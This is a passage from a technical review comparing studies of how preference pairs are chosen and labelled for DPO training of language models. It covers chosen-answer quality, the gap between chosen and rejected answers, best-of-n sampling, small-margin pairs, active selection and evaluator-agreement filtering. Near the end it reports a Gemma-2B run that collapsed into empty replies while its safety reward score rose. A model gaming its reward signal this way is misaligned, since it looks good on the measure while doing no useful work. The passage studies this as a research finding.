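The size of the policy might matter, because a model with 1 billion parameters may copy a habit more easily than it learns better reasoning. Curci and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and single pairs improved them little or not at all. But those were finished chat models, and even the judged data improved them by less than two points, so these results are weak evidence about an SFT model of that size.

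The generators also differed. Geng and colleagues got their best result by pairing chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, two models fairly close to the policy in ability. Curci and colleagues didn't try that pair. In three of their five pairs, the chosen responses came from a model with 27 or 32 billion parameters, while the policies had 1 to 7 billion.

Curci and colleagues generated answers with little randomness, at a temperature of 0.2, which could have exaggerated the models' habits. Suppose that on every prompt the larger model has a 70% chance of using bullet points and the smaller one a 40% chance. The formula gives an accuracy of 65%. With no randomness, each model always takes its more likely option, so the larger one always uses bullet points, the smaller one never does, and the accuracy is 100%. However, Geng and colleagues used no randomness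 for their Llama pairs, and those worked, so temperature is unlikely to be the main reason.

Training settings may have mattered more. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate suitable for the judged data badly damaged policies trained on single pairs, so they extended the learning-rate search for single pairs to much lower values. This was fair to the method, but a policy may hardly change at the lowest rates, which could explain why so many gains are close to zero.

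The judge's effect is the hardest to isolate. Curci and colleagues' judged dataset differs from their single pairs in both the number of generators and the labeller. Geng and colleagues changed only the labeller, and the average score barely moved. If GPT-4o's disagreements with the size rule were unrelated to style, a stylistic shortcut that predicted 75% of the size-based labels would have predicted only about 65% of GPT-4o's. The lack of improvement suggests that such shortcuts did little harm to Geng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy.

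Nobody has yet made the same change for OLMo2-1B-SFT. A judge could relabel the single pairs from Curci and colleagues without any new answers. If the policy then gained several points, the size labels were at fault. If it still gained nothing, the problem lies in the answers, and a developer would need different generators whether or not they could afford a judge.

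## Which answers to pair and which prompts to label

After choosing a generator and a labeller, a developer still has to decide which answers to pair and which prompts to label. Geng and colleagues concluded that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters most, and that it can improve a policy even when the chosen answers are mediocre. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result and the quality of the rejected ones matters much less.

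### Where the DPO loss leads

The paper derives a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ turns up as the chosen one and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that it turns up as the rejected one, and suppose the two draws are independent. For any answers $a$ and $b$, pairs that prefer $a$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs that prefer $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards match these odds, so each answer's implicit reward must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. The policy is then

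$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. With a beta of 1 and rejected answers from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to write exactly like the chosen answers. The researchers conclude that it would be unreasonable to expect a policy to do much better than the chosen answers.

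But DPO runs rarely use a beta of 1. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 50% of the time, the chosen answers are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 50%. At a beta of 1, the pairs multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, which raises the policy's accuracy to 60%. At a beta of 0.1, they multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises it to 98%. If the reference model had started at 80%, already better than the chosen answers, the same pairs and beta would raise it to 99.6%. The formula therefore supports delta learning at least as well as it supports a ceiling. Real training, however, stops far short of the minimum of the loss, and the exponent, 1/beta, amplifies a difference in style just as strongly as a difference in correctness.

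Preference pairs contain no direct evidence about an answer they leave out, but training on them can still change that answer's probability. According to another of the paper's theorems, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs. That can't be right for a network whose answers share parameters. When Razin and colleagues trained on "No" and "Never", "Yes" gained the most probability even though it wasn't in the pairs.

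### Changing one answer at a time

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The researchers took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which Geng and colleagues also used, and collected five answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant 2, a smaller public dataset. A reward model sorted the answers into five tiers, from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

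| Chosen over rejected | OpenAssistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low over worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium over worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High over worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best over worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best over low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best over medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best over high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the gap to a fixed rejected one, so the larger gain isn't due to quality alone. Comparing best-over-high pairs with low-over-worst pairs is fairer, since both use neighbouring tiers. Training on the best-over-high pairs scored 7.8 points higher.

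The researchers then built UltraFeedback datasets with controlled reward scores. With the gap between chosen and rejected answers held at about 3.5, raising the average reward of the chosen answers from −5.15 to −2.98 lifted the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the gap at about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 lifted the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. Each extra point of reward thus raised the win rate by between 2 and 4 points. When only the rejected answers changed, each extra point of gap added less than one point of win rate. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

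Much of this depends on the benchmark, though. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, all seven UltraFeedback pairings in the table raised the score, from 76.8 before DPO to between 78.6 and 80.8. Low over worst reached 79.3, close to best over worst at 80.4.

### When online DPO becomes imitation

The paper also analyses a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. While margins are small, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half. The rejected answers then cancel out, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own answers:

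$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The method then reduces to SFT on the chosen answers plus a small KL penalty.

In the usual form of online DPO, the labeller picks which of the policy's answers to reject, so the rejected answers aren't a random sample of its output and don't cancel out. The result therefore has little bearing on the online methods that Lanchantin and colleagues tested.

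The experiment agrees with the theory in the special case. On UltraFeedback's best answers, SFT reached a win rate of 35.8% and online DPO 37.6%, and their scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point. But ordinary DPO, trained on pairs of the best and worst answers, scored 77.4 on IFEval and 62.2 on TruthfulQA, while SFT on the same chosen answers scored 74.1 and 57.1, so including the rejected answers evidently helped.

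### Seven positions in the reward distribution

If the quality of the chosen answer matters, an easy way to improve it is to sample more answers and keep the best. The usual recipe is to sample about five answers per prompt from the policy and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled many more and found that the results mostly stopped improving. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

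To find out why, they treated the 200 rewards for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked seven answers per prompt: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those with rewards closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of four models and trained 84 policies. The "base" models had gone through SFT on UltraChat, and the "instruct" models were their developers' chat versions.

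| Chosen over rejected | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ over $\mu-2\sigma$ | 11.0 | 29.6 | 10.3 | 20.2 |
| $\mu$ over $\mu-2\sigma$ | 14.3 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ over $\mu-\sigma$ | 17.5 | 43.7 | 13.7 | 29.6 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu+\sigma$ | 15.9 | 34.6 | 11.2 | 21.9 |
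| $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.5 | 48.2 | 18.1 | 32.6 |
| Best over $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| Best over worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Best over worst of 5 | 16.6 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

The problem with pairing the best answer with the worst is the choice of rejected answer. Replacing the worst of 200 answers with one scoring near $\mu-2\sigma$ added 5 points for Llama instruct, but less than 1 for Mistral instruct.

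Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting, since the best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss. They also argue that with $n$ samples, the best and worst rewards lie roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ apart, and that putting such a large difference into the DPO loss leaves almost no gradient. But the reward model's scores never enter the DPO loss, so their size can't affect the gradient directly. The argument might still hold indirectly, if answers that far apart are so easy to distinguish that a tiny change in the policy produces a large margin.

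It may also matter that the policy rarely gives an answer as bad as the worst of 200. Making such answers even rarer has much less effect on what users see than making rare excellent answers common.

In line with this asymmetry, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen answer and the worst of 5 random samples as the rejected one. Results improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200 for all four models, except for a slight drop for Llama instruct between 100 and 200. Returns diminish quickly, since the best of 5 draws from a normal distribution averages about $1.2\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of 200, which takes 40 times as many draws, averages about $2.7\sigma$.

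### Chosen quality or gap

The 21 datasets also bear on the dispute with delta learning, because they vary both the quality of the chosen answer and its gap from the rejected answer on one scale. Chosen quality matters: with the gap held at $2\sigma$, moving the chosen answer from $\mu$ to $\mu+2\sigma$ raised Llama instruct's win rate from 38.8% to 47.8%. The gap matters too, but only up to a point for this model. With the chosen answer held at $\mu+2\sigma$, widening the gap from $\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ raised the win rate by 13 points, and widening it further to $4\sigma$ added almost nothing. For Mistral instruct, the gap continued to matter up to $4\sigma$.

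Delta learning's most surprising prediction also holds here. In the second row of the table, all four models improved even though the chosen answers were clearly worse than the policy's average answer. Random labels might also have produced some of that gain.

These results fit Geng and colleagues' finding that the benefit of a wider gap levels off. If most of the gaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were already past that point, that would explain why widening them did little. The studies still disagree about whether it helps to improve chosen answers that are already better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues found little benefit, but they averaged results over 11 benchmarks, most of them with checkable answers. The evidence that better chosen answers help comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge may reward polish that wouldn't raise the score on a mathematics test.

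One experiment could settle this by training the Tülu 3 SFT model on datasets that use the same prompts and cover every combination of chosen-answer quality (below, at or above the policy's own average) and gap between chosen and rejected answers (narrow or wide). Each generator would have to write as many chosen answers as rejected ones, so that style couldn't predict the label. If a sufficient gap is all that matters, the wide-gap datasets should work equally well at every level of chosen quality. If chosen quality matters most, scores should rise with it at both gap sizes, on GSM8K as well as AlpacaEval 2. A rise on AlpacaEval 2 alone would mean that both sides had correctly measured different things.

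### Pairs that are too close or too difficult

In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs differ by less than one rating point, so a developer who discards pairs with small differences loses a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the dataset into three groups by rating difference and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the policy did on AlpacaEval 2. Inconsistent labels and likelihood displacement could both explain this.

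The researchers then tried another way to use these pairs, called MixDPO. It runs DPO on the other pairs, from the widest difference to the narrowest, then runs SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs that differ by less than half a point. SFT avoids both problems, because it doesn't matter which of two good answers the labeller preferred, and it doesn't train the model against a rejected answer.

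| Llama-3-8B after SFT, then | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. They also credit the SFT stage with reducing overlong answers, but the raw win rate exceeds the length-controlled one by 22 points with MixDPO and by 7 with DPO. This suggests that MixDPO's answers benefited more from their length, perhaps partly because of how it orders the pairs.

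The method is also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the win rate to 3.8%, about where the model started. This may be because two answers with similar ratings can both be bad. An answer rated 2 paired with one rated 1.5 counts as close, but imitating the better one will teach the policy to write poorly. Requiring a high rating as well as a small difference would test this explanation.

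A pair can also be hard for the policy even if the labeller finds it easy. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by this kind of difficulty. As Pang and colleagues describe it, the method, SelectiveDPO, measures a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss in validation and drops the pairs with the highest loss. A high validation loss means that a trained model still can't rank the answers as labelled, either because the label is wrong or because the distinction is too hard for the model to learn.

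In Pang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, SelectiveDPO had a much higher raw win rate than plain DPO (30.4% against 16.8%) but a slightly lower length-controlled rate (8.9% against 9.4%). With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored only 3.3% against DPO's 19.5%, which is so low that something probably went wrong in the run. SelectiveDPO was a competing method in these tests, so its scores are weak evidence about how well dropping difficult pairs can work.

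### Active selection against random choice

All the methods so far need scores for every answer before choosing among them. Active learning tries to use fewer labels by predicting which ones will be most informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO, with a judge that labelled only some of the possible pairs.

The active method first estimates how uncertain the policy is about each prompt by averaging the negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and keeps the most uncertain prompts. From these, it picks the pairs of answers whose implicit rewards differ the most. The alternative is to label the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

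The researchers used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge labelled the training pairs and then compared the trained policy with its SFT starting point. In the 27 combinations they report, random choice had the higher win rate 17 times, and its average was about 2 points higher. It won every time the judge was a GPT-5 model:

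| Prompts and policy | Judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

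A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the SFT model, so active selection produced no gain in two of these rows. It also took about 20 times as long per round, at 181 seconds compared with 9.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own answers are already so informative that choosing among them adds little. The selection rule may also explain the result. Its uncertainty estimate isn't adjusted for length, so it favours prompts with long answers. The second stage selects pairs with large differences in implicit reward. There are no such differences before the first update, and later the policy learns little from these pairs if it already ranks them correctly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

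Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs from harmlessness prompts, it lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks under one reward model and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it lost almost nothing. Results varied enormously between the three runs, so a single failed run probably accounts for most of each loss. On UltraFeedback prompts, active selection didn't reliably prevent losses. With the weakest reward model, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection but gained 1.1 under random choice.

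In one of the collapses, Gemma-2B's replies shrank until all 16 sampled ones were empty, while its win rate under the safety reward model rose above 70%. Choosing pairs differently cannot make up for a labeller that rates empty replies above written ones.

### Keeping only what the evaluators agree on

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) label all their data and then discard nearly all of it. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts, for a total of 54,236 answers. Three copies of Qwen3-8B with different instructions rated every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from the ratings.

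Yao and colleagues counted an answer as good if all three of its ratings were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. The ratings also had to have a variance below 2.5. Only 1,871 answers (3.45%) met these criteria, split almost evenly between good and bad. They were used mainly to train with KTO, which doesn't need paired answers.

| Training | Data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.41 |
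| KTO on the kept answers | 1,871 answers | 7.50 |
| KTO on random candidates | 1,871 answers | 7.10 |
| KTO on UltraFeedback | 20,000 answers | 7.25 |
| DPO on pairs from the kept answers | 742 pairs | 7.35 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 10,000 pairs | 7.08 |

The KTO result is only 0.09 above the starting model, although it compares well with the other rows. The improvement on IFEval is clearer, from 52.7% to 57.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same procedure lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 7.80.

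Some results from changing one part of the filter at a time are hard to reconcile. Using other evaluators or instructions replaced 15% to 29% of the kept answers but lowered the MT-Bench score by at most 0.05 points. Removing the flaw-finder added only 172 answers but lowered the score by 0.26. The effect of the variance rule is also puzzling. Three ratings between 7 and 10 can exceed a variance of 2.5 only if they lie near both ends of that range, such as 7, 7 and 10, and the same applies to ratings between 1 and 4. Yet removing the rule increased the number of kept answers from 1,871 to 4,297. Yao and colleagues may have chosen their settings partly because those happened to score well.

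The evidence for DPO is even weaker. Pairs need a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and only 614 prompts had both. Training on the resulting 742 pairs gave a better score than training on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but both scores were below the starting model's. The two runs also differed in who wrote the answers, who labelled them and how long training lasted. With batches of 16, DPO made about 46 updates on the small dataset and 625 on the large one. If training on the large dataset was harming the model, stopping that run after 46 updates might have given just as good a score.

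Three further DPO runs on the same 54,236 answers would separate these explanations. One would use 742 random pairs from the pool, labelled by the same evaluators' average rating. If it matched 7.35, the benefit would come from on-policy answers or short training, not from the filter. (Yao and colleagues trained KTO on random candidates but don't say how they labelled them.) Another run would use the 742 pairs with the widest difference in average rating, whether or not the evaluators agreed. The kept good and bad answers are 6.8 points apart on average, so filtering for agreement could simply be selecting wide gaps. The last run would pair the best and worst of the four answers to every prompt, to test whether discarding 96% of the candidates helps. Agreement itself would explain the benefit only if the filtered pairs beat all three, with the number of updates matched, and also beat the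 model that had no preference training.
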